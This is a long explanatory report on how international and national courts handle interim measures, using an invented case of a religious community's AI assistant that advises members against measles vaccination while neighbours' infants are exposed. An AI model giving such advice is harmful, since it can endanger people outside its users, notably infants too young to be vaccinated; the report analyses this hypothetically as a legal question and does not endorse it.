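# Interim measures on a community's AI while an outsider's harm claim is pending

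## What is an interim measure, and why would one be aimed at a community's AI?

An interim measure is a binding order that governs the parties' conduct until a court or regulator makes a final decision on the claim. International courts often call it a provisional measure. National courts usually issue it as an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction can also be a permanent remedy at the end of a case. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the United States federal courts, traces the injunction to ancient Rome, where the chief magistrate could command or forbid an act. The English Court of Chancery developed it further from the late fourteenth century. One of the Center's examples is an order that stops a developer from tearing down a historic landmark. Someone seeking that order would want it early, because a final judgment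 can't save a landmark that has already been torn down.

Courts decide the merits of a claim, meaning whether it is right in fact and in law, after hearing the evidence, the experts and the argument. In a complicated case this takes months or years. A judge who orders an interim measure acts before most of that has happened, and so may restrain someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong. This is uncomfortable even when the defendant is a property developer, and more so when the defendant is a self-governing community and the order would restrict an AI that the community set up to follow its own values.

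### The community's AI and the outsider

A community's AI is an AI system that a self-governing group runs or configures to follow the group's values. The group could be a religious congregation, an indigenous nation or a cooperative. An outsider is someone who is not a member of the community and has not agreed to bear the effects of its AI.

Such systems are not hard to make. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading AI models moral dilemmas drawn from religious texts and scored how well their advice fitted the user's professed faith. When the models did not know the user's tradition, they defaulted to secular, therapeutic advice, and every model failed some believers. A single line identifying the user as a practising adherent produced a faithful first answer, but the models tended to give way when the user pressed for a more convenient one. A longer guide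 based on the tradition's own sources improved the first answer and made the models less likely to give way. A community may therefore be able to do much of the work by writing a good guide, without engineers.

Communities also have ordinary reasons to want their own AI. *JaleesBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants make good spiritual company, cites a test in which the best model matched consensus Sunni principles only 66.5% of the time. It also cites a study of 27 models and 150 everyday ethical questions, in which the models brought up religion less often than the people surveyed expected. A group that finds general-purpose assistants don't reflect its faith can set up its own without wishing its neighbours harm.

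Members want an assistant that keeps to the teaching when they waver, but their neighbours may not. If the teaching affects people who live nearby, an assistant that repeats it to every wavering member may affect those people more than one that gives way. This is an inference from the finding about steadiness, since Kadous and colleagues scored faithfulness to the user's religion, not consequences for third parties.

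### An invented case

This report uses an invented case as its running example. A religious community of 20,000 people runs an assistant tuned to its teachings. When members ask about measles vaccination, the assistant advises against it. Some parents in the next town have babies who are too young for the vaccine and so depend on the people around them not catching measles. These parents claim that the assistant lowers vaccine uptake and endangers their children. The community says that members who refuse the vaccine would have refused it anyway. Judgment is twelve months away, and the parents want the assistant restricted until then.

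The two sides agree on what the assistant tells members, and neither needs to dispute that measles is dangerous to infants. They disagree about how many members would have vaccinated their families if the assistant had not existed or had not discussed vaccination. Nobody can answer that in the first week of the case, and it may still be hard to answer in the twelfth month.

The parents also have almost nowhere to go except a court or a regulator. They do not use the assistant, so they cannot switch to another one, and they have no vote on how the community configures it because they are not members.

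### How an AI can serve its users and harm someone else

An AI can harm people even when nothing has gone wrong with it. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains why by distinguishing two meanings of "aligned". Direct alignment means that the system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of the wider society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them.

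In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and the system turns out to increase political polarisation. If the developer is dismayed because he never wanted this, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he specified his goal too narrowly. If he finds out and carries on, possibly with identical software, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

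The assistant in the vaccine case is directly aligned, since it teaches what the community teaches, as the community wanted. There is no bug to fix, so better engineering would not help the parents, and a remedy would have to take another form. Kolt (2025) argues more generally in *Governing AI Agents* that aligning an AI only with a single user's goals leaves out the costs to third parties. He adds that the law of agency has long recognised that people who delegate to human agents can impose such costs too.

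It is harder to say whether the assistant is socially aligned, and the definition does not settle the question in the parents' favour. Korinek and Balwit accept the economic result that no acceptable voting rule or formula can turn everyone's preferences into one complete and consistent ranking for society. Social alignment therefore constrains an AI only on choices where people broadly agree. On other matters a society may agree to leave operators free to choose, and Korinek and Balwit consider that freedom valuable in itself. They ask for a balance that society would accept, not for zero externalities. They also observe that small groups agree on more than large ones, so a system can fit the norms of the group that runs it while violating those of the surrounding country.

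Both sides of the vaccine case can find support here. The parents will point out that saving lives is one of Korinek and Balwit's own examples of something nearly everyone agrees on. The community will answer that religious counsel among its own members is the sort of thing an open society leaves alone. Both are right in general, but which argument governs depends heavily on whether the assistant changes what members do, and that has to be decided on the merits. If it does not, there is no externality to internalise.

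Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a bad outcome does not show that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through its interactions with people and institutions. He also stresses thresholds, where a small change in behaviour tips a complex system into a very different state. The paper draws on other people's results and does not report an experiment, but its argument fits the vaccine case fairly well. An answer on a phone can influence a member's choice, which affects the community's vaccination rate, which in turn can allow a chain of infections to reach a baby. Any single answer might make no difference. So the parents do not need to show that the assistant malfunctioned, and it helps the community little to show that it worked as designed.

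### Why waiting is a decision

A judge who cautiously does nothing until the facts are in leaves the assistant running for twelve months, which is what the community wants and what the parents came to court to prevent. Babies commonly get their first dose of measles vaccine at around one year old, so most of the babies in the claim will be old enough for it by the time judgment arrives. If the assistant endangers them, it does so mainly during the wait. A final order could protect babies born later, but any protection the court gives these babies would have to come almost entirely from the interim decision.

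A judge can get that decision wrong by restricting the AI when the claim later proves unfounded (a wrongful grant) or by leaving it unrestricted when the claim later proves right (a wrongful refusal). No procedure removes both errors, because a judge who demands stronger proof before acting will make fewer wrongful grants but more wrongful refusals.

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts machines and organisations, Perez (2026) finds the same two failures with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the button. He died ten days later. But anyone can press the button and the escalator stops immediately, so pressing it without cause can injure riders. The judge in the vaccine case has a harder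 decision than a bystander at an escalator, who can at least see whether someone is trapped.

Perez also offers some evidence on how often harmful AI gets stopped. He had two language models from rival companies independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nothing stopped the system. Where the harm was informational, economic or societal, the system could often have been stopped, but nobody had clear legal authority to order it. Bad advice about vaccines would fall into that group.

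Presumably nobody had asked a court for anything in most of these incidents, so the 80% is not a rate of wrongful refusal. The finding about missing authority is also less certain than the headline number makes it appear, because the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved their differences. Cases of the opposite error, in which somebody wrongly shut down a harmless AI, would hardly ever appear in a catalogue of harms.

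Wrongful grants do cause harm, and some of it outlasts the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the United States government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the halt because the government had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico anyway, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Interim orders can also last for years. The data company hiQ won a preliminary injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking its automated collection of data, and an appeal court upheld it twice. More than five years after the dispute began, a court enforced LinkedIn's contractual ban on such collection, and the parties agreed to a permanent order against hiQ. The case shows that a party that wins an interim order can later be restrained itself, but it doesn't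 clearly prove that the early injunction was a mistake, since LinkedIn prevailed on its contract and by settlement.

An interim measure can do further harm when it restrains an AI that people talk to. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and generative AI, points out that an injunction against a model also prevents lawful uses of it, and counts this as a harm to speech. In the vaccine case, a wrongly granted order could deprive members of religious advice for a year, either on vaccines alone or on every subject, depending on how broadly the judge writes it.

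Restricting an assistant is therefore not automatically the safe choice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) counts an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours its user at society's expense, or if it favours society at the user's expense, for instance by unduly limiting the user's freedom for a collective goal. This scheme was written for design, not court orders. Applied to the vaccine case, it implies that a judge who restricts the assistant on a bad claim has replaced a system that was treating people properly with one that is not.

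### Where the rules come from

International courts, national courts and regulators all make orders of this kind. International courts make them against states, which are self-governing and resent interference. National courts make them every day and have the most detailed methods for comparing the harm of acting with the harm of waiting. Regulators can often move fastest. Perez describes how the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. These courts and regulators apply different legal tests, but they all consider in some form what will happen if nobody acts before the final decision.

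Communities can also ask for interim measures to protect their own interests. Religion News Service's *Judge blocks Arizona lithium drilling* describes one such case, in which a federal judge temporarily stopped exploratory drilling that leaders of the Hualapai Tribe said would harm land they had used for ceremonies for centuries.

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published work that applies any of the three to a community-run AI. Perez comes nearest. He considers courts, agencies and both kinds of error, but he writes about highly autonomous agents, not an assistant that a community configures for its members. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) discusses injunctions against AI that government agencies use. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* mentions preliminary injunctions but sets them aside. Courts have made interim orders about AI, such as the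 Delhi High Court's injunction over deepfakes of a cricketer, recorded in the OECD's *Delhi High Court Orders Removal of AI Deepfakes Targeting Yuvraj Singh* (2026), but that order required online platforms to remove content and was not directed at a self-governing group. The rules are well established, but applying them to the 20,000 people and their assistant is an argument by analogy. The analogy is weaker in some places than in others, and the first weakness is that a religious community is not a state.

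## When do international courts order a party to stop before judgment?

Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, so neither the parents nor the religious community could appear before it. Its rules are still a sensible place to begin, because every party it restrains governs itself, and because its judges have argued for decades about how much a claimant should have to show before it orders a party to stop.

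Article 41 of the Court's Statute, its founding treaty, lets the judges order provisional measures "to preserve the respective rights of either party" if they consider that the circumstances require it. The article doesn't list the circumstances, so the judges have worked them out case by case. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) counts five requirements in recent orders, all of which a state must satisfy to obtain a measure.

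### The five requirements

The Court needs prima facie jurisdiction, meaning that it must appear at first sight to have the power to decide the whole dispute. States come under that power only by consent, often through a clause in a treaty. At this stage the judges want a reasonable basis for thinking that the clause covers the case, but they need not be certain. *Declaration of Judge Nolte* repeats a warning from an earlier judge, Hersch Lauterpacht, that governments may stop accepting the Court's authority if accepting it exposes them to interim orders in cases that the Court plainly cannot decide.

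The rights that the claimant wants to protect must be plausible, so that states aren't restrained over baseless allegations. The Court first spelled out this requirement in 2009, in Belgium v. Senegal. Belgium relied on the Convention against Torture to demand that Senegal either prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. The judges found the right plausible because it followed from a possible interpretation of the convention, but they refused the measure because they saw no urgent risk.

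The measure must also be linked to the right being claimed. A state that claims a right to clean river water could ask for limits on discharges into the river, but it could not use that right to have a border crossing closed. Lawyers have argued about this requirement much less than about plausibility, and they don't quite agree on when it began. Foysal, in Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025), dates it to a 2007 order, while Saengkrai and Yüksel find the first clear statement in 2008.

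The claimant must show a risk of irreparable prejudice, which is harm to its rights that no final judgment could repair. It must also show urgency, which is a real and imminent risk that the harm will happen before that judgment. The two often depend on the same facts, and Nolte treats them as a single condition.

All five requirements test the claimant's case. None of them asks directly what the order would cost the state that has to obey it.

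### Binding since 2001

That gap mattered less while lawyers could still argue that the orders were only advice. The English text of Article 41 uses soft wording, giving the ICJ power to "indicate" measures. The Court ended the argument in 2001, when it held in LaGrand that such orders create legal obligations. The case concerned two German nationals whom American courts had sentenced to death, although nobody had told them of their right to help from the German consulate. Before the final judgment, the Court had ordered the United States to take all measures to suspend the execution.

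Requests for interim measures have since become common. Saengkrai and Yüksel count them in 2 of the Court's first 40 cases, up to 1970, and in 60 of 164 by March 2024. They also reviewed every measure requested up to the end of 2024 and found that after LaGrand, states asked for more measures, and the Court granted fewer exactly as asked and more in part. It granted markedly fewer in disputes without fighting or an imminent threat to life.

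These are associations, and the Court's caseload changed over the same years. Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* links 15 of 26 recent measures to the Security Council's deadlock or lack of interest, which leads states to bring the Court conflicts that the Council has not dealt with. Still, judges probably became more careful once their orders had legal force.

### What has to be plausible?

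States argued over plausibility before the Court formally required it. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on their shared river. Uruguay's lawyers said that the Court could not protect rights whose legal basis looked clearly inadequate at first sight. Argentina's lawyers replied that the Court had never demanded such a check. The majority left the point open. Judge Abraham thought the Court had missed an opportunity to settle it. He reasoned that a binding order restricts a state's sovereign freedom, so the judges should look at least briefly at the merits before making one.

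When the Court adopted the plausibility requirement three years later, Belgium had to show only that the right it claimed might exist in law. Since then the judges have often required more. Lando (2018), in *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice*, distinguishes legal plausibility, which means that the claimed right might exist, from factual plausibility, which means that the other state's conduct might have breached it.

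The Gambia v. Myanmar, a case about the Rohingya minority, shows the difference. The Genocide Convention clearly protects groups from genocide, so a purely legal test would have been easy to meet, but the judges also cited United Nations reports on atrocities in Myanmar. They have looked for some evidence of this kind in most recent cases, but not all. Saengkrai and Yüksel think that the approach depends partly on what the parties argue, and they conclude that a cautious claimant should bring evidence from the start.

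Some critics want a stricter test for interim orders. Beamguard, a law student at Columbia, argues that the Court should always require both a right grounded in the treaty and a breach that is plausible on the facts. Her main example is Ukraine's 2022 case against Russia, in which the Court issued a binding order and later found that it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. The example supports her only in part, because a closer reading of the treaty might have revealed the lack of jurisdiction, but more evidence about the facts would not have. Lando notes that plausibility and jurisdiction can overlap when the claimed right comes from a treaty.

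The late Judge Cançado Trindade proposed replacing the plausibility test with one based on human vulnerability. He complained that his colleagues could interpret plausibility however they liked because the majority had never explained it. Under his test, judges would ask how grave and urgent the situation was, and whether people faced further irreparable harm. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Reinventing an ‘Unfortunate Invention’* (2024), the law students Grover and Singh set out this proposal and two replies. Peters answers that judges should assess vulnerability in light of how plausible the alleged crimes are. Schondorf warns that a nominal threshold would erode the orders' authority.

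Grover and Singh would keep the word "plausibility" but assess it with a four-item checklist: the relative strength of the two states, the effects on third parties, imminence, and aggravating or mitigating conduct. The last two have little to do with whether a right exists, so the checklist seems more like a new general test than a definition of plausibility.

In a case like the parents', vulnerability is an appealing ground for an order because it shows what is at stake for the claimant, but it is not evidence that the respondent is causing the danger. Babies too young for a vaccine are about as vulnerable as anyone can be. They would be just as vulnerable if the assistant had no effect on vaccination, in which case an order against it would protect nobody.

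### Refusals with most of the test left out

In 2025 Foysal accused the Court of applying its own requirements selectively, citing three cases in which it refused interim measures. In Nicaragua v. Germany, the judges refused without going through any of the five requirements. Mexico v. Ecuador followed an Ecuadorian police operation at Mexico's embassy in Quito. Ecuador had promised to protect the embassy, so the judges found no urgent risk and relied on that alone. In Equatorial Guinea v. France, they considered only plausibility, although both states had argued about jurisdiction at length.

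The Court defended itself in Mexico v. Ecuador by pointing out that the requirements are cumulative, so if one is not met, the request fails and the judges need not examine the others. Judge Iwasawa added that shorter reasoning does not change the requirements. Judge Tladi has accepted a flexible approach where the respondent has given assurances and there is no urgent risk, but he objected when the Court used it in Equatorial Guinea v. France, because France had given no assurances.

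Nolte agreed with the result in Mexico v. Ecuador but not with the reasoning. He argues that the Court should have considered jurisdiction first, because a court without jurisdiction should not decide whether a situation is urgent. He adds that if Mexico returned with an urgent request, the Court could hardly refuse it for lack of jurisdiction without admitting that it should have said so the first time. Foysal's Verfassungsblog article argues that judges who skip this work on a first request may only be postponing it to the next.

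Nolte's point about jurisdiction is hard to answer. His wider complaint is weaker, and he concedes that judges may sometimes leave plausibility undecided when a request clearly isn't urgent. The Court refused the request in all three cases, so it did not restrain anyone after applying only part of the test. The claimants, however, lost without learning what the judges thought of the rest of their case.

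### Pulp Mills: a refusal and the judgment four years later

The Court eventually decided the merits of the 2006 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, so its interim assessment can be compared with the outcome. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform the other, through a joint river commission, before approving works that might significantly harm the other. Argentina complained that Uruguay had approved mills without following this procedure, and feared that they would pollute the river and damage tourism. It asked the Court to suspend the permits and the building work.

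Uruguay answered that a suspension would very probably end both projects, the largest foreign investment in its history. It expected them to add 2% to its national income once they were running. It argued that losing them would irreparably damage its own right to develop its territory.

Argentina applied to the ICJ on 4 May 2006, according to the Court's summary of *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006). Ten weeks later the judges refused interim measures by fourteen votes to one. In the *Pulp Mills* (2006) order, they thought the final judgment could remedy any breach of the consultation rules by Uruguay. They had no evidence that building the mills threatened irreparable damage to the river. Pollution from running the mills was not imminent, because neither would open before August 2007, and Argentina had not shown that the pollution would be irreparable.

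The judges said that Uruguay was building at its own risk, because a final judgment might require it to modify or dismantle the mills, and that Argentina could make a new request if the facts changed. They also noted Uruguay's offer of continuous joint monitoring.

The Court gave judgment in April 2010, when one mill had been operating for more than two years. It found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its environmental duties, according to the ICJ's press release on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). On pollution, the refusal looks right in hindsight, although the judges found only no conclusive evidence of harm, which is weaker than finding that no harm occurred.

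The court declared, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had broken the rules on consultation, but the mill stayed and Argentina received no compensation. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, blame an artificial division between procedural and substantive duties for leaving Argentina with only the declaration. Argentina might understandably have felt that it had lost its right to prior consultation while it waited, much as it had predicted in 2006.

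The Court concluded in 2010, however, that the treaty had barred construction only until the negotiations ended on 3 February 2006, three months before Argentina filed its case. If the judges had granted the suspension in July 2006, they would have stopped Uruguay for nearly four years from building what it turned out to be entitled to build. The suspension would have been wrongly granted, even though Uruguay had violated the right that the order was meant to protect.

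The idea that a party proceeds at its own risk works reasonably well for a pulp mill, because a court can later order the state to take the building down. A court cannot undo a baby's measles infection, so a judge who applied the same idea to the vaccine case would place the risk on the wrong people.

### Southern Bluefin Tuna: an order without a judgment

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg reached the opposite interim result in 1999. Australia and New Zealand wanted Japan to stop an experimental fishing programme for southern bluefin tuna, which it was running without their agreement. According to the ITLOS press release *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (Provisional Measures)*, all three countries accepted that the stock was severely depleted, but there was scientific uncertainty about which measures would conserve it. The tribunal therefore decided that the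 parties should act with "prudence and caution", and its order barred Japan from experimental fishing beyond its existing quotas until the case was over.

The tribunal was working under a different treaty from the ICJ, and at least one of its judges thought that the threshold was different too. Laing (1999) wrote in *Southern Bluefin Tuna* that such orders depended mainly on whether they were appropriate, which was a matter of discretion, rather than on whether the harm was irreparable. The ICJ might therefore have refused on the same facts, so the tuna order is not evidence that scientific doubt satisfies the ICJ's five requirements.

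The parents would like this precedent, but it involved a different kind of uncertainty. Every tuna that Japan caught left one fewer in the sea, and the tribunal was cautious because no one knew how much fishing the stock could bear. The parents need a judge to act on doubt about whether the assistant has any effect at all. The tuna order alone can't settle whether precaution should extend that far, because that depends on how to weigh errors.

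A separate panel of five arbitrators was to decide the merits. Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case* reports that on 4 August 2000 the panel held that it had no jurisdiction, so it never dealt with them. The three countries had signed their own tuna agreement in 1993, and the panel read that agreement as excluding the procedure that Australia and New Zealand had used. The interim order lapsed when the case ended.

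So Japan had spent just over eleven months under an order made for a case that the arbitrators could not decide. Lauterpacht had worried about this situation, and it happened even though the judges in Hamburg had looked at jurisdiction in a preliminary way. An interim order can be the only ruling anyone ever gives on a party's conduct. Nobody established whether Japan's fishing was lawful, so we can't conclude that the order was wrongly granted, and the stock may have benefited from it.

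### How often states obey

Khayyat, in Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), estimates that states have complied with the substance of the ICJ's interim orders in around 50% of cases since 2001. Beamguard reports a similar figure and says that it is falling. According to Khayyat, however, states have always filed compliance reports when the Court ordered them to.

The Court cannot force a state to obey an interim order, and the legal consequences of disobedience are mild. The wronged state usually gets a declaration that the order was breached. Saengkrai and Yüksel describe how Nicaragua broke an interim order by continuing works in territory that Costa Rica claimed. Costa Rica had to return for another order, and the Court still declined to make Nicaragua pay the costs of the extra proceedings.

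Still, a party has to obey an interim measure even if it is right about the merits. In 2017 the Court told Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, but Russia kept its ban in place. In 2024 the Court decided that Ukraine had not proved the ban to be racial discrimination, but it still held Russia responsible for breaching the order. The Mejlis case also shows that interim measures can protect a community's institutions as well as restrict them.

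Since 2 February 2026 the Court has been somewhat better able to monitor what states do. An amended Article 78 of its Rules expressly allows it to require compliance reports within a set time, which it was already doing. It must now also consult the parties and then publish each report, or parts of it, as soon as possible, unless a party objects and the Court decides otherwise. According to Khayyat's Völkerrechtsblog post, the Court had already published all twelve of Myanmar's reports in January 2026, almost 1,600 pages, with comments from The Gambia. Neither state had objected, so nobody yet knows how the Court will treat an objection.

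Publicity may shame states into complying. But according to an analysis in the Open Legal Blog Archive, a state that fears exposure might stop reporting, and one that does report might write for the public instead of the judges. The rule doesn't expressly give the opposing state a right of reply. It has been in force for eight months, too short a time to tell which effect will be stronger.

### The parents' request under the five requirements

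Suppose, by way of analogy, that a national judge borrowed the ICJ's test for the vaccine case.

Jurisdiction would be easy to establish, because a national court doesn't need the community's consent. Plausibility would be much harder, and the result could depend on which version of the test the judge applied. Under the lenient approach in Belgium v. Senegal, the parents would need an arguable legal right against a body that gives dangerous advice to other people, which some legal systems might recognise. Under the stricter approach, they would also need some evidence that the assistant changes what members do, such as a fall in vaccinations after its launch or a few members who say it changed their minds. In the first week they may have neither, and the community holds the records of what people asked and what the assistant told them.

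The link requirement would probably rule out suspending the whole system, unless the community was unwilling to restrict the vaccine answers alone or could not show a way to do so. Stopping the assistant from answering questions about vaccines is clearly connected to the babies' safety, but stopping it from answering questions about fasting would not make any baby safer.

Measles can kill an infant, so the harm would be irreparable. But the judges in Pulp Mills also considered whether a suspension would help, and noted that Argentina hadn't shown that stopping work would undo the economic damage it complained of. A judge could ask the parents the same question, and the dispute about cause and effect would then bear on irreparable harm as well as plausibility.

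The parents have a stronger case for urgency than Argentina had, because the assistant is already answering questions, while the mills were more than a year from opening. But the danger to the babies depends on whether measles is circulating nearby. With no cases in the region, a judge might refuse the request and invite the parents to return if an outbreak began. That would help them less than it helped Argentina, because ten weeks is a long time in an outbreak.

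The community could also offer a binding assurance, as Ecuador did. It might promise that, until judgment, the assistant will direct vaccine questions to a doctor. A judge who trusted the promise could find that no urgent risk remained, and the community would keep control of its own system.

Under the five requirements, the parents would have a fair chance of a narrow order if they could point to an outbreak and some evidence of influence. Their chance would be poor without that evidence. This is an estimate of how the ICJ's reasoning would carry over, and a judge persuaded by the tuna order could well be more generous.

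### Where a community differs from a state

The ICJ is cautious about interim orders in large part because states accept its authority voluntarily and could stop accepting it if it issued such orders too easily. A religious community cannot withdraw from the law of the country it lives in, so a national judge need not fear driving it away. An indigenous nation whose authority rests on a treaty is closer to a state in this respect than a congregation or a cooperative is.

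States also appear before the ICJ as formal equals. A state without a judge of its own nationality can appoint one for the case, and the judge Argentina appointed cast the only vote in its favour in July 2006. The community cannot appoint a judge to the national court, and its members may suspect that the judges share the neighbours' view of vaccines. The parents have less access to information and fewer resources than Argentina had. A treaty entitled Argentina to information about the mills, and it had a joint commission to receive that information and the resources of a government. The parents may have a lawyer, but they have no right to see how the assistant works until a court gives them that right.

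ICJ and national orders differ most in enforcement. The ICJ's measures take effect in roughly half of cases, whereas a national judge can impose fines or harsher penalties, so the community will usually have to comply. A mistaken national order is therefore more likely to do real damage to the party it restrains. Many national courts weigh that damage before granting an injunction, but the ICJ's test has no separate step for doing so.

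## When do national courts grant an injunction before trial?

National judges usually compare the harm an injunction would cause the defendant with the harm that waiting for trial would cause the claimant. But countries differ in what a claimant must show before judges make this comparison, so a claimant could get an injunction in one country and be refused one in another on the same evidence.

American lawyers call the usual order a preliminary injunction. A judge normally grants it after hearing both sides, and it lasts until trial or until the court orders otherwise. A temporary restraining order is a shorter emergency order that keeps things as they are until the judge can hear argument about a preliminary injunction.

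### The Navy's sonar and the four factors

The leading American case is Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008. The US Navy was training crews off southern California to use powerful sonar to find quiet submarines. Environmental groups said that the sound injured whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should first have prepared a full environmental impact statement. A trial judge let the exercises continue under conditions, including that crews shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

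The Navy challenged that condition and one other, and the Supreme Court struck out both. It held that a claimant must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The appeal court had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm because the groups' legal case was strong, but the justices thought this too lenient.

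The groups would have lost even if they had shown that irreparable harm was likely, because the justices said the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed that harm. The justices never decided whether the Navy had broken the law. The condition about nearby mammals was already narrow, so a court may refuse even a limited measure.

The Navy also pointed to forty years of training in those waters without a documented injury from sonar. The groups replied that the whales most at risk dive so deep that nobody would notice their injuries. The parents have much the same difficulty, because a member who skips a vaccination appointment leaves no sign that the assistant influenced the decision.

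### Serious questions

American courts had disagreed about the test for decades before Winter. Vaughn (1990), in *A Need for Clarity*, found three versions in use. Some judges made the claimant prove every factor. Others let a strong showing on one factor make up for a weak showing on another. A few required the claimant to show either probable success and possible irreparable injury, or serious questions on the merits and hardship tipping decidedly in its favour. Vaughn preferred balancing, and complained that lawyers spent their time arguing about which test applied.

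After Winter, a possibility of irreparable harm is no longer enough, but the Supreme Court did not say whether severe hardship can still compensate for a doubtful case on the merits. The federal appeal court for Virginia and its neighbours decided in 2009 that it cannot, while the one for California and other western states decided in 2011 that it can. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) therefore describes "two variants of the same standard". Under the first, the claimant must satisfy Winter as written. Under the second, often called the sliding scale, a claimant who raises only serious questions on the merits can still obtain an injunction if the balance of hardship tips sharply in the claimant's favour, irreparable harm is likely and the order is in the public interest.

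Elon Musk asked a California judge to stop OpenAI from turning itself into a for-profit business. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found it a "toss-up" whether anyone had created the charitable trust that his claim relied on, and held that a toss-up was not a likelihood of success. But an even chance does seem to raise a serious question, so under the second variant a claimant in that position can go on to argue about hardship.

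### The English test

English judges apply an even lower threshold. In American Cyanamid v. Ethicon (1975), an American company held a patent on an artificial absorbable surgical stitch. Ethicon, which dominated the British market with catgut stitches, was about to launch an artificial one. The Court of Appeal refused an interim injunction because it thought the American company had not shown even a provisional case of infringement.

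The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored the injunction. Lord Diplock said that judges should not try to resolve conflicting written evidence or difficult points of law at this stage. The claimant needs to show only a serious question to be tried, meaning a claim that is not frivolous. The judge then asks whether money could compensate the claimant for waiting, and if not, whether the claimant's promise to pay for losses caused by the order could compensate the defendant. If money would not adequately compensate either side, the judge weighs the remaining consequences, which English lawyers call the balance of convenience. If these are even, it is prudent to keep things as they are. The judge considers the strength of each side's case last, and only if the undisputed evidence shows that one is much stronger.

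Ethicon had not begun selling, so an injunction would not close any factories or put anyone out of work. Without one, surgeons might have grown so used to Ethicon's product that a court could not realistically take it away after trial. Diplock remarked that interrupting an established business does more damage than delaying a new one. His point favors the community, because its assistant is already running.

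### One set of evidence, three results

Suppose the assistant has advised against measles vaccination for a year, and over that time the share of the community's one-year-olds with a first dose fell from 85% to 76%. Five members have signed statements that the assistant changed their minds. The community blames a popular preacher who began speaking about vaccination at about the same time. Measles has reached the district, and the parents ask only that the assistant stop answering questions about vaccines. After reading everything, the judge thinks the parents have a 40% chance of winning at trial.

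With a 40% chance of winning at trial, the parents would probably be refused an injunction under Winter as written. The Supreme Court has never fixed a percentage for "likely", but a judge who reads it as more likely than not would refuse the order without considering the danger to the babies. Under the sliding-scale test, a 40% chance raises a serious question. Losing the assistant's help on one topic for a year would be a real loss to the community, but a small one compared with an infant's death, so the judge could well find that the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the parents. That finding would be much harder to make if they had asked for the whole assistant to be switched off.

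An English judge would probably also reach the balance of convenience, because money cannot compensate for a child's death and the loss of a year's religious advice is hard to value in money. The judge would then weigh the gravity of the harm against Diplock's reluctance to interrupt something established. The parents would have a good chance of getting an injunction, though the English rules on restraining speech could reduce it.

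If there were no measles in the district, no particular baby would be likely to catch it within twelve months, and perhaps none would, even if the assistant did lower vaccination. Both American variants require likely irreparable harm, so the parents could fail under both. An English judge has more room to weigh a small chance of very serious harm. The case for multiplying the size of a harm by its probability is strongest here, because a fixed threshold of likelihood excludes most rare disasters.

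### What an early injunction is for

Judges often say that a preliminary injunction preserves the status quo until trial. Other lawyers think the aim is to minimise the total irreparable harm from injunctions wrongly granted or wrongly refused. John Leubsdorf developed this idea in 1978, and others later turned it into a formula.

Samuel Bray, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defends a third account, on which the order protects the court's power to give a useful remedy at the end of the case. He argued for it within existing doctrine in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (2026), he sets that doctrine aside and asks what such orders would be good for if judges were starting again. He finds that an early ruling can also reveal how the judge sees the case, which may prompt a settlement, and can bring forward the final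 decision. He considers this last function unnecessary because a judge can hold the trial sooner, as the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI offered to do.

How much the merits should count depends on the purpose of a preliminary injunction. If the purpose is to preview the decision, only the merits matter. If it is to preserve a remedy, Bray thinks the judge mostly needs to know what irreparable harm each side would suffer, and should use the merits only to estimate how likely those harms are. He would also count irreparable harm to third parties. He warns judges against trying to prevent every interim harm, since a preliminary injunction has drawbacks of its own.

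The vaccine case fits this account well, because a remedy after trial would come too late for most of today's babies. A judge following Bray would focus less on whether the 40% meets a threshold and more on what would be lost by wrongly granting or wrongly refusing the injunction. But the merits and the harm both depend on whether the assistant changes anyone's mind, so the judge would soon have to consider the merits.

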